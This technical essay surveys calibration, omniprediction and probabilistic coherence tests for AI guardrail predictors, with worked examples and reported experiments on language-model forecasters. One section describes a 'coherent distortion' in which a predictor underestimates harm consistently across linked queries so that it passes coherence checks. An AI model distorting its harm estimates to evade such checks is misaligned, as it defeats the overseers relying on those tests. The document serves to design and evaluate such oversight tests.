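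U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires even less. It guarantees that any decision maker with bounded losses does at least as well by acting on the forecasts as by always taking the same action. A forecaster who predicts a 25% chance of rain on every dry day and a 75% chance on every wet day has no U-calibration error, because acting on those forecasts never does worse than a fixed action. But the forecaster is still badly miscalibrated, and someone who carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is at least 80% would get wet every time it rained.

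### Predictors that ignore useful information

A calibrated predictor can still be uninformative, and the CDL doesn't measure this. If a third predictor forecasts 0.08 for both history and biology questions, its CDL is zero, but the guardrail releases everything and loses 0.03 more than it would by blocking biology. No test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can detect this extra loss, however many decisions it covers, because the forecasts don't separate the two subjects.

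Omniprediction addresses this by comparing the predictor with a set of benchmark predictors over a set of loss functions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) defines an omnipredictor as one that meets the following condition for every benchmark and every loss function: someone who acts on the omnipredictor does at least as well, within a tolerance ε, as someone who acts on the benchmark. If the benchmarks include a simple predictor that gives history 0 and biology 0.16, then the predictor that gives both subjects 0.08 falls short by 0.03. The guarantee is for people who might otherwise have used one of the benchmarks, and it is only as strong as the best of them. It doesn't ensure that anyone can estimate their own loss in advance.

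A related approach requires calibration within subgroups. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is calibrated for the members of each one, such as patients with a particular medical history. Gopalan and Hu describe how multicalibration for a rich enough collection of groups implies omniprediction against benchmarks built from the same collection. The predictor then supports good decisions for many loss functions, even though the definition of multicalibration does not involve a loss function.

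For each of the three examples, the table gives the extra loss from acting on the forecasts compared with several alternatives. An order-preserving correction is one that never makes the lower of two forecasts the higher one.

| Alternative | Chemistry and software, threshold 0.04 | History 0.07, biology 0.09 | Both 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single action for all questions | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Best swap of actions | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
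| Best order-preserving correction | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Best correction of any kind | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Best action for each subject | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Multicalibration by subject catches all three errors without anyone having to guess the threshold, but finding enough outcomes in each group is difficult. If a group makes up 1% of queries and the tester needs 240 outcomes from it, a random sample has to contain about 24,000 outcomes. Ten yes-or-no features divide the queries into 1,024 groups, which together need about 246,000 outcomes even if they are all the same size. And if someone has to list the groups in advance, the guarantee won't cover a dangerous kind of question that nobody thought of.

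*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) stays closer to decision calibration. It compares the decision maker's choices with a set of benchmark policies, and the benchmark can differ for each action the decision maker took. Besides decision calibration, this requires decision cross-calibration, which ensures that the predictions also give the right loss for the actions the benchmarks would have taken. If both conditions hold approximately, no choice of benchmarks would have done much better than the decision maker.

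### How many outcomes the wider guarantees need

Nobody can estimate the CDL reliably from a finite sample without further assumptions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a perfectly calibrated predictor returns values spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the decision maker's loss is the squared error of the forecast. In any sample, every forecast is different. With hindsight, the decision maker could have replaced each forecast with the outcome that followed it, for a loss of zero. The CDL calculated from the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true CDL is zero.

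One solution, used in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025), is to keep every loss function but compare the forecasts only with corrections from a chosen family. Each correction is turned into a yes-or-no rule for whether the corrected forecast exceeds one half. The amount of data a family requires depends on the VC dimension of these rules, which is the largest number of forecasts that the rules can label in every possible way. Order-preserving corrections produce rules with a small VC dimension, so a moderate sample is enough.

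Smooth corrections, which change no faster than the forecasts themselves, need an unlimited sample, even though smoothness usually makes a class of functions easier to learn. A smooth correction can move slightly above and below one half, and the yes-or-no rule assigns a different action to each side.

For the feasible families, Gopalan and colleagues replace the search over loss functions with a weighted calibration error, which is the largest value of E[w(p)(y − p)] over a set of weights w. Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. They build the weights from the family's yes-or-no rules and the rules that select all forecasts up to some value. The resulting error matches the decision loss up to a quadratic factor. Roughly, a weighted error of 0.1 means a decision loss on the order of 0.01 to 0.1. That is precise enough to certify a predictor with a very small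 error, but it leaves a wide range of possible losses for a mediocre one.

The simplest useful version is a form of threshold calibration, which different papers call cutoff, interval or proper calibration. It measures the largest error over any interval of forecasts, weighted by the share of cases in that interval. For the chemistry and software predictor, an interval containing only the forecast 0.02 has an error of 0.04 on half the cases, which gives a weighted error of 0.02. A small cutoff error guarantees that no order-preserving correction would reduce the loss much. But at the threshold of 0.04, the best correction reverses the order of the forecasts, and the best order-preserving one removes only half of the avoidable loss. Bairaktari and colleagues found in experiments that the cutoff error stopped tracking swap regret when the best correction did not preserve order. This matters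 less for a guardrail with two actions, because another bound limits swap regret to a multiple of the cutoff error, and that multiple grows with the number of actions.

Cutoff calibration and CDL are also separate requirements. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) constructs one sequence of forecasts whose total CDL stays bounded while its total cutoff error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, and another that is worse on CDL than on cutoff error.

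Some calibration measures that are easier to estimate give no direct guarantee about decisions. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives rain a 50.01% chance on days that stay dry and 49.99% on days when it rains. These forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of those of a calibrated forecaster who always says 50%, so a measure based on that distance is almost zero. But someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is at least 50% gets it wrong every day. Adding noise to the forecasts prevents this, because the two values become hard to tell apart and the person is right about half the time. In general, when noise is added, a distance of ε from calibration leads to a decision loss of order √ε, and no processing of the forecasts can improve on that rate. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) points out that a guarantee relative to other calibrated predictors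 weakens as those predictors get farther from the one in use.

Bairaktari and colleagues likewise change how people respond to forecasts. The decision maker rounds each forecast at random to a neighbouring multiple of 1/m, so that the rounded value is right on average, and then takes the best action for that value. Many forecasts then share a value, so a comparison made in hindsight can no longer assign each forecast its own action. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), estimates the decision loss after rounding, with m chosen from the powers of two to balance that loss against the rounding error 1/m. If the SCDL is α, anyone who rounds as prescribed has a swap regret of at most 4α, for any losses between 0 and 1 and any number of actions.

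The error in estimating the SCDL from T outcomes shrinks as 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, so reducing it tenfold requires a little over 100 times as many outcomes. The best earlier measure with the same guarantee, a version of ECE on rounded forecasts, requires 1,000 times as many. The paper proves that no measure with this guarantee can do substantially better than the SCDL.

Covering every bounded loss function still takes many outcomes where harm is much worse than a refusal. If harm has a loss of 1 and the guardrail's threshold is 0.01, a refusal has a loss of 0.01. Limiting regret to a tenth of that, or 0.001, requires an SCDL of 0.00025. At a rate of 1/√T, reaching that SCDL would take roughly 16 million outcomes, ignoring constants and logarithms. By comparison, if harm follows about 0.5% of the answers that one known guardrail releases, about 19,000 outcomes are enough to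 estimate that rate to within 0.1 percentage points. An operator who knows the threshold and expects to keep it therefore has a good reason to test for that decision alone.

### When acting on the forecast is the safest rule

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that decision calibration for one decision is a good reason, in a worst-case sense, to act on the forecasts, although the history and biology example seems to show otherwise. Suppose a decision maker knows the forecasts and knows that their average is right within each action region, but knows nothing else about how the forecasts relate to outcomes. Each rule for turning forecasts into actions has a worst average result consistent with this knowledge. The rule with the best worst case, called minimax optimal, is to act on the forecasts as if they were correct.

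In the example, the guardrail's operator knows only that the rates of harm for history and biology average 0.08. Releasing everything has a loss of 0.08 whatever the two rates are. Blocking biology has a loss of 0.05 if all the harm comes from biology, but if it all comes from history, the rates are 0.16 for history and 0 for biology, and the loss is (0.16 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.13. Without knowing which is true, a cautious operator should release everything. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that a better rule exists, but it shows that the operator can't safely find that rule from the forecasts and the guarantee alone.

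Acting on the forecasts is minimax optimal for every decision maker in a group if the predictor's average is right in each of their action regions. Ten decision makers with three actions each would need 30 regional averages to be right, or fewer if some regions coincide.

For a decision outside the group, the safest rule can be different. Kiyani and colleagues show that if the forecasts are right on average only within certain bins, the decision maker should act on the bin's average forecast and ignore the individual values. This rule suits the operator who lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.04, because the old test established only that chemistry and software together average 0.04. Acting on that average means treating both subjects alike, for a loss of 0.04. Trusting the individual forecasts leads to a loss of 0.05 here, and could have led to 0.06. Until a new test at 0.04 is complete,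 the operator should not use the forecasts to treat the two subjects differently.

This kind of caution lowers average utility when the forecasts are better than the guarantee requires. Kiyani and colleagues tested their robust rule on staffing decisions for a bicycle-sharing scheme, using a forecasting model that satisfied a weaker condition than decision calibration. On ordinary test data, acting on the forecasts gave an average utility of 0.474, and the robust rule gave 0.463. When the researchers changed the outcomes to hurt decisions based on the forecasts as much as the condition allowed, acting on the forecasts gave 0.393 and the robust rule gave 0.412. A second trial, with housing investments, showed the same pattern.

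### Outcomes with more than two values

For a yes-or-no question, the probability of harm is enough to work out the expected loss of any action. When the outcome is a quantity and the predictor returns only its average, that average isn't always enough. An accident that injures ten people one time in ten and an accident that always injures one person both injure one person on average. If the loss grows with the square of the number injured, the expected losses are 10 and 1. A predictor can handle this loss by also predicting the average square, but other losses may require thousands of extra averages, or infinitely many.

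Tang and colleagues prove that if the decision maker always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss, testing decision calibration with m predicted quantities takes at least on the order of √m outcomes. If the decision maker instead responds smoothly, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss), the number of outcomes needed does not depend on m. It grows only polynomially in the number of actions and 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance.

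A larger β makes the response closer to always choosing the best action. The guardrail table assigns a loss of 100 to harm and 1 to a refusal, so a query with a 0.012 chance of harm has a predicted loss of 1.2 if allowed and 1 if blocked. With β at 10, a smooth guardrail would still allow the query about 12% of the time. That randomness may be acceptable for an investor but is harder to defend for a guardrail.

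When a classifier chooses among many classes, a user may care mainly about knowing their own loss in advance. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) gives a direct test of this. For a given user, the test compares the utility expected from each prediction with the utility obtained, then finds the interval of expected utilities with the largest total gap. Because it groups cases by expected utility instead of action, it can catch errors that decision calibration for the same decision misses. For the guardrail that releases history and biology answers, the expected losses are 0.07 and 0.09. These fall into different intervals, so the errors no longer cancel.

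An overcautious guardrail that blocks every chemistry question passes this test, just as it meets the narrower definition from Derr and colleagues. Hegazy and colleagues say they aim for reliable estimates of utility, not for the best decisions. They also find that identifying the user with the worst gap in a rich class of users is infeasible, but checking the gap for a user who supplies a particular utility function is often feasible. A company could therefore offer each new customer a test for their own decision, even if it can't certify the classifier for all possible customers.

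### Choosing among several answers

A guarantee for a wide class of losses may still cover only actions that each depend on a single forecast. Many systems generate several candidate answers, score each and use the one with the best score. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) examines this process in language models, with one model writing the candidates and another giving a confidence score for each. The researchers first calibrated the scores on individual answers. When the system then picked the best of 16 candidates, the chosen answers' scores were too high in 111 of 113 pairs of models. In one test with 32 candidates, accuracy among chosen answers in the same confidence range fell to 78%.

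A plausible reason is that the rejected candidates carry information about how hard the question is. If fifteen other answers all scored lower, the question may be hard, and the sixteenth is then less likely to be right than its score suggests. The scores were correct on average over all answers, but not over the answers chosen for scoring highest.

An operator who asks for 16 plans and runs the one with the lowest predicted harm could be misled in the same way. When the researchers set thresholds on individual answers to keep errors at 5%, the chosen answers still exceeded that rate in 44 of 67 pairs. Calibrating on the answers the system selects reduced the gap without retraining either model, but the tester has to know the selection rule and the number of candidates, and test again when either changes.

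## Coherence tests weighted by the decisions they can change

Testing decision calibration requires outcomes. A forecast about 2035 can't be scored until 2035, and the outcomes of blocked actions are never observed. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from the courts, where nobody can verify a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is in jail.

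One proposed test checks whether a model's answers fit together. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Argentina can't win without getting through the group stage, so a tester can know before the tournament begins that at least one answer is wrong.

### The common tests

| Test | Rule | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
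| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A have the same probability | 0.30 and 0.45 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | A 0.5, B 0.4 |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | A 0.3, B 0.6, both 0.4 |
| Product rule | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | A 0.5, B given A 0.4, both 0.3 |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | B 0.5, A given B 0.2, A given not B 0.4, A 0.5 |

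Testers usually put each query to the predictor in a separate session, so that it can't adjust one answer to match another.

A failed test shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. In the negation test, the size of the failure also sets a minimum for the larger error. Suppose the correct probability of A is a, and the predictor answers p for A and q for not-A, where p + q = 1 + d. The two errors, p − a and q − (1 − a), add up to d, so at least one answer is off by |d|/2 or more.

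For the answers 0.6 and 0.6, d is 0.2, so at least one of them must be wrong by at least 0.1. If the correct probability is 0.5, both are wrong by exactly 0.1, so no better bound is possible. Passing the test gives no bound, because coherent answers can still be badly wrong.

### De Finetti's betting argument

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti justified the rules of probability with an argument about betting. He treated each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and assumed the forecaster must buy or sell at that price. If the forecaster gives both A and not-A a probability of 0.6, a bettor can sell the forecaster one ticket on each for a total of 1.20. The bettor then has to pay 1 on exactly one of the tickets, and so makes 0.20 whatever happens. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a bettor can construct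 one exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce them all.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked as a measure of incoherence. If pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a ticket sold), and Mᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, the measure is

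max over stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of ( min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢ − pᵢ) )

This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent answers, which is the smallest t such that changing each answer by at most t can make them all coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of this older result. For any set of bets, the bettor's profit under the worst outcome equals the expected profit under the worst probability distribution over outcomes. By the minimax theorem, the best guaranteed profit stays the same if the distribution is fixed before the bets. Against a fixed distribution, the best bet puts the whole stake on the answer that differs most from the distribution's value, so the expected profit equals that difference. The worst distribution for the bettor makes this largest difference as small as possible, and that minimum is t.

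In the example, a profit of 0.20 on two tickets is 0.10 per unit staked, which again equals the d/2 bound. The same method works for larger groups of answers. In one case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two non-overlapping ranges of stock returns, but 0.8167 to the combined range. The combined probability exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.0334, so at least one of the three answers is off by 0.0111 or more.

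This measure gives a gap near zero the same weight as one near 0.5, although going from 1% to 2% doubles a risk. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead use bets with logarithmic payoffs. For the negation test, the guaranteed profit is then

−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Two answers that should sum to 1 miss by 0.1 if they are 0.5 and 0.6, and also if they are 0.89 and 0.01. The logarithmic measure is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because it gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measures gaps in log-odds for a similar reason. Both measures suit a guardrail better than the plain gap does, since a guardrail's threshold is usually close to zero, but neither takes account of where the threshold is.

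### Experiments in 2023 and 2024

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants in all. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it was above 0.2. Their monotonicity test used quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest. Their Bayes' rule test compared P(A) × P(B given A) with P(B) × P(A given B). These were the shares of strong violations:

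| Test | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The figures for Bayes' rule are high partly because the researchers scored violations by the square root of the gap between the two products, so any gap above 0.04 counted as strong. When they asked the same question four times, random variation explained less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations.

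They also instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and results for Bayes' rule did not improve. Training or prompting a model to pass one test may therefore not improve its results on the others.

The same researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Its evaluations of equivalent positions usually agreed but occasionally differed enormously. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more of these large differences than random sampling did. Random tests can therefore make a strong model look more reliable than it is.

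Paleka and colleagues extended this work to ten tests and eight language models. For most models they used 500 groups of linked questions per test, 200 based on forecasting websites and 300 on news articles. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as large as giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to a question and its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation tests on website questions and 52% on news questions. It failed 41% of the product rule tests on website questions and 66% on news questions.

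They then tested whether coherent models were also accurate, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Across models, product-rule violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on website questions and 0.71 on news questions. Negation violations were a much less dependable guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 on website questions and −0.36 on news questions.

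Paleka and colleagues note that a model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and total-probability tests. It also passes the consequence and conjunction tests, but it fails the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) built their tests by combining answers to separately asked questions, a method psychologists had used on people. They also observe that constant answers of 0.5 would violate the probability identities they tested in much the same way as human judgments do.

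### Results from 2026

More recent models can be much more coherent, but they vary widely. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's returns on 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, though both measures ranked the models similarly. The researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns two, five and ten years ahead. Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but the test still detected incoherence, with profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

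Measured incoherence also depends on how testers ask the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 linked questions in a single query, incoherence almost disappeared. It rose when they asked one question at a time and mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. A guardrail usually receives its queries separately and surrounded by irrelevant detail, so tests should present them the same way.

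Potash tested total probability on seven models, using questions similar to those a guardrail must answer. For example, a model might read the track records of several news sources, then estimate whether a source is careful and whether its report is true. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, at 0.37.

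Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from persistent incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had average gaps of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging repeated answers should reduce them, but Gemini's persisted and averaging won't remove them. In every model, larger gaps were correlated with larger errors against the known answers (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62).

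Answers can also look coherent because they are extreme. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence was so often near 100% that it satisfied the product rule trivially, since 1 × 1 = 1. The researchers then estimated confidence from how often the model repeated an answer. On 31% of two-step questions, confidence in the whole question was higher than confidence in the second step when the model was given the correct answer to the first.

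Developers can make a predictor more coherent without making it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove negation or paraphrase violations. The forecasts became more consistent on those tests, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other tests. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a program that searched for Dutch books. Exploitable negation errors fell about a hundredfold, but in half the training runs the models ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term, which requires known outcomes, prevented this.

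### Weighting a violation by the decision

Suppose the loss is 20 for harm and 1 for blocking, so the guardrail blocks when the probability of harm is 0.05 or more. A user asks for a set of laboratory steps. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.03 to harm from releasing them, so the guardrail releases the answer.

Let E be the event that the steps work. The predictor also gives E a probability of 0.4, and harm given E a probability of 0.2. By the product rule, the probability that the steps work and lead to harm is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the linked answers imply that the probability of harm of any kind is at least 0.08. The threshold lies between the direct answer of 0.03 and the implied value of 0.08. If 0.08 is right, releasing has an expected loss of 20 × 0.08 = 1.6, which is 0.6 more than blocking.

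This suggests a weight for violations. Let b be the loss from blocking, h the loss from harm, p the predictor's direct answer for the probability of harm, and p′ the probability implied by its linked answers. If p and p′ are on the same side of the threshold b/h, the weight is zero. Otherwise it is |h × p′ − b|, the extra expected loss from acting on p when p′ is right. If the linked answers imply only a range, p′ is the value in that range closest to p, which gives the smallest loss consistent with those answers.

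| Question | Direct answer | Implied value | Gap | Change of action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, request 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Release to block | 0.6 |
| Harm, request 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Block to release | 0.2 |
| Harm, request 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | None | 0 |
| Harm, request 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | None | 0 |
| A film wins an award | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | None | 0 |

The largest gap in the table, for the film award, does no harm because no decision depends on that question, but the smallest can lead the guardrail to block an answer it should have released.

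None of the experiments above weights violations in this way. Li, He and Li (2026) come closest in *Beyond Calibration*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and counted how often a threshold of 0.5 would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. This happened in 32 of 480 pairs for Jev and in 57 for Qwen3.8-27B when that model stated its probabilities in writing. Counting how often the two probabilities missed a sum of 1 by more than 0.1 would reverse the ranking, since this happened in 19.0% of pairs for Jev and 11.9% for Qwen.

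Jev's violations were also larger when its answers were closer to 0.5. The average gap was 0.142 for answers within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 for answers below 0.1 or above 0.9. The smaller gap looks reassuring for a guardrail with a low threshold, although 0.018 is more than a third of a 0.05 threshold.

Most gaps will matter only when the direct answer is near the threshold. The gap between 0.03 and 0.08 is about 1.03 in log-odds, far above the averages Potash measured. With a gap of 0.26, the average for GLM and Gemini, a direct answer below a threshold of 0.05 would have to be above about 0.039 for the implied value to cross the threshold.

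After finding a violation, the operator still has to choose an action without knowing which answer is wrong. If 0.08 is right, releasing loses 0.6 more than blocking. If 0.03 is right, blocking loses 0.4 more than releasing. If those are the only two possibilities, the operator should block when the chance that 0.08 is right exceeds 40%.

The better choice may depend on the model. On questions where Potash found large gaps, the value calculated from linked answers was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% for Haiku. An operator might therefore block with Gemini and release with Haiku. But these percentages are weak evidence about harm probabilities of a few percent, because they come from 25 and 32 cases and all the correct answers were between 0.1 and 0.9.

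Another option is to replace the answers with the nearest coherent ones. Dragonevskiy describes a result that seems to favour this. If the adjustment minimises the total squared change, it lowers the total squared error whatever happens. For example, changing the probabilities of A and not-A from 0.6 each to 0.5 each lowers the total from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not A occurs. But the guarantee covers only the total, so the one answer that determines an action can get worse. If the correct probability of A is 0.6 and somebody acts when the stated probability is at least 0.55, the adjustment wrongly stops them from acting.

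The weight also leaves out useful information. For request 3, the guardrail should release the answer at either probability, but the operator expects a loss of 0.2 when it may be 0.8. Someone who needs accurate loss estimates can't ignore that violation. A large gap on a question that affects no decision may also indicate that the predictor is unreliable on similar questions that do affect decisions.

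### Relevance passes upstream

The question of whether the steps work doesn't directly determine an action. It matters because the probability of harm depends on it. If e is the probability of E, u is the probability of harm given E, and v is the probability of harm given not-E, total probability requires

P(harm) = e × u + (1 − e) × v

An error of x in e therefore changes the probability of harm by x × (u − v). If harm is equally likely whether or not the steps work, no error in e affects the decision.

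Suppose e is 0.4, u is 0.2 and v is 0.01, so the probability of harm is 0.08 + 0.006 = 0.086 and the guardrail should block. An error of 0.1 in e changes the probability of harm by 0.019. e would have to fall by 0.19, to about 0.21, to bring that probability down to the threshold of 0.05. A smaller error in u is enough, a fall from 0.2 to 0.11. Underestimating v cannot change the action, because the probability of harm would still be 0.08 if v were zero.

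The same calculation applies to events further upstream. Let F be the event that the steps come from a peer-reviewed method. Suppose F has a probability of 0.4, and the steps work with probability 0.7 if F is true and 0.2 if it isn't, which again gives E a probability of 0.4. If F affects harm only through E, an error in F's probability is multiplied by 0.5 and then by 0.19 to give the error in the probability of harm. F's probability would have to fall from 0.4 to about 0.02 before the guardrail released the answer. A tester interested only in this decision has little reason to check F, but F might affect thousands of other decisions.

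The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues describe can answer a query directly from its neural network or more slowly, by averaging over intermediate statements such as E. A separate component, the Explainer, proposes these statements, but the predictor supplies their probabilities and the probability of harm given each, so an upstream error about E passes into the slower answer. Comparing the two answers is a total-probability test. Potash designed his experiment with this system in mind.

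The predictor's own answers can mislead a tester who uses them to judge which questions matter. If the predictor wrongly gives harm the same probability with and without E, E will appear irrelevant. The tester should also try other plausible values for u and v, taken from experts or past cases, before deciding that a question doesn't matter.

### A coherent distortion

In the original example, the direct answer of 0.03 conflicted with 0.4 for E and 0.2 for harm given E. Suppose another predictor also gives harm a probability of 0.03, but lowers E to 0.1 and gives harm without E a probability of about 0.011. Total probability now gives

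0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.03

The answers pass the test, and the guardrail releases the steps. No bettor can guarantee a profit from these answers, because they all come from one probability distribution. But if the correct probability of E is still 0.4 and the other two answers are right, the probability of harm is about 0.087. Releasing the steps then has an expected loss of about 1.73, compared with 1 for blocking.

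A simpler distortion would give every harm a probability of zero in every context. Those answers would be coherent too, but anyone who asked about an obviously dangerous case would notice the error. The distortion above is harder to spot because the probability of harm given E is still 0.2, so the predictor appears to account for the danger of working steps.

The false value for E has to agree with the answers to linked queries. The predictor must give not-E a probability of 0.9, give "the steps work and lead to harm" 0.02, and keep both figures the same however the queries are worded. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would need to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that training is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident. But ignorance can also produce a coherent set of wrong answers, for example if the data contained few records of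 successful laboratory work.

Evidence about E can expose the error in either case. A laboratory can try the steps without releasing them. One success proves little, since the predictor gave E a 10% chance, but a series of similar requests is more informative. If the predictor's probability of 0.1 is correct in each of 20 independent cases, the steps will work in five or more of them only about 4% of the time. If the correct probability is 0.4, this will happen about 95% of the time.

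Waiting for evidence about harm would be slower and more dangerous. Distinguishing a 3% rate of harm from an 8.7% rate, with a 5% chance of error in either direction, takes roughly 170 released answers. About 15 of them would lead to harm if the higher rate were correct.

If nobody can try the steps, a tester can look for indirect evidence. Suppose a literature search shows that 40% of similar requests use peer-reviewed methods, and past replications show that such methods work 70% of the time. The average probability of E across these requests must be at least 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A predictor that gives E a probability of 0.1 each time contradicts this evidence, even if it also gives false answers about F that are consistent with 0.1. Estimates from experts, or from a predictor trained on different data, can also help if they don't share the predictor's error.

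Evidence about E helps only if the predictor's error is in its probability for E. A predictor could instead keep that probability at 0.4 and lower the probability of harm given E from 0.2 to 0.05. If the probability of harm given not-E were about 0.017, the total probability of harm would again be 0.03. Laboratory trials would then confirm the predictor's answer about E, and the guardrail would still release the steps. To find this error, the tester needs evidence about what people do with steps that work, such as records of past misuse.

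## Ranking tests by value of information

Anyone who can run only a few tests has to choose them before seeing any results. It helps to compare each test's value of information, which is the loss it is expected to prevent. This value depends on which decision the result will inform, and a test of a predictor can inform two different decisions.

The first is the action taken on a single answer. In the laboratory example, harm has a loss of 20 and blocking a loss of 1. The predictor gives harm a probability of 0.03, but its linked answers imply 0.08. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 30% chance that 0.08 is right and a 70% chance that 0.03 is. The average probability of harm is then 0.045, so the guardrail should release the steps, for an expected loss of 0.9. A test that showed which figure was right would have a 30% chance of leading the guardrail to block, which would reduce the expected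 loss from 1.6 to 1. The test is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

The second decision is the tester's choice to deploy the predictor or withhold it, which affects every later request. If a distorted predictor wrongly released 83 answers like this one, each adding 0.6 to the loss, the extra loss would be about 50. A test can be useful for this decision even if no action depends on the answer to its question. For example, a question about film awards would be worth asking if distorted predictors failed it much more often than other predictors. A test may inform both decisions, but its two values can't be added, because a tester who withholds the predictor no longer needs to correct its answers.

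### Perfect information and sample information

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the calculation for business managers deciding whether to pay for an experiment. The expected value of perfect information is the average saving from learning the truth before acting. The expected value of sample information is the average saving from a real test, which can mislead. If θ is the unknown truth, a an action, ℓ the loss and z a test result, these values are

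perfect information: minₐ E[ℓ(θ, a)] − E[ minₐ ℓ(θ, a) ]

sample information: minₐ E[ℓ(θ, a)] − E[ minₐ E[ℓ(θ, a) | z] ]

The value of perfect information and the value of a test are both measured from the loss of the best action without further information. Perfect information lets the decision maker choose a separate action for each possible truth, while a test lets them choose one for each possible result. Ronald Howard, who developed the same idea in 1966, imagined a clairvoyant who knows the truth and asked how much a decision maker should pay to learn it.

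Suppose there is a 10% chance that a predictor is distorted. Deploying a distorted predictor has a loss of 50, deploying an undistorted one has none, and withholding either has a loss of 4. A test raises an alarm for 80% of distorted predictors and 5% of undistorted ones. Its value takes six steps to calculate:

1. Find the best choice without the test. Deploying has an expected loss of 0.10 × 50 = 5 and withholding has a loss of 4, so the tester withholds the predictor.
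2. Find the probability of each result. An alarm has a probability of 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, and a pass has a probability of 0.875.
3. Update the chance of distortion. It is 0.08 / 0.125 = 64% after an alarm and 0.02 / 0.875 = 2.3% after a pass.
4. Find the best choice after each result. After an alarm, deploying has an expected loss of 32, so the tester still withholds. After a pass, deploying has an expected loss of about 1.14, so the tester deploys.
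5. Average the losses from these choices: 0.125 × 4 + 0.875 × 1.14 = 1.5.
6. Subtract this from the loss without the test: 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

With perfect information, the tester would withhold only distorted predictors, for an expected loss of 0.10 × 4 = 0.4. Perfect information is therefore worth 3.6, and this test provides about 70% of that.

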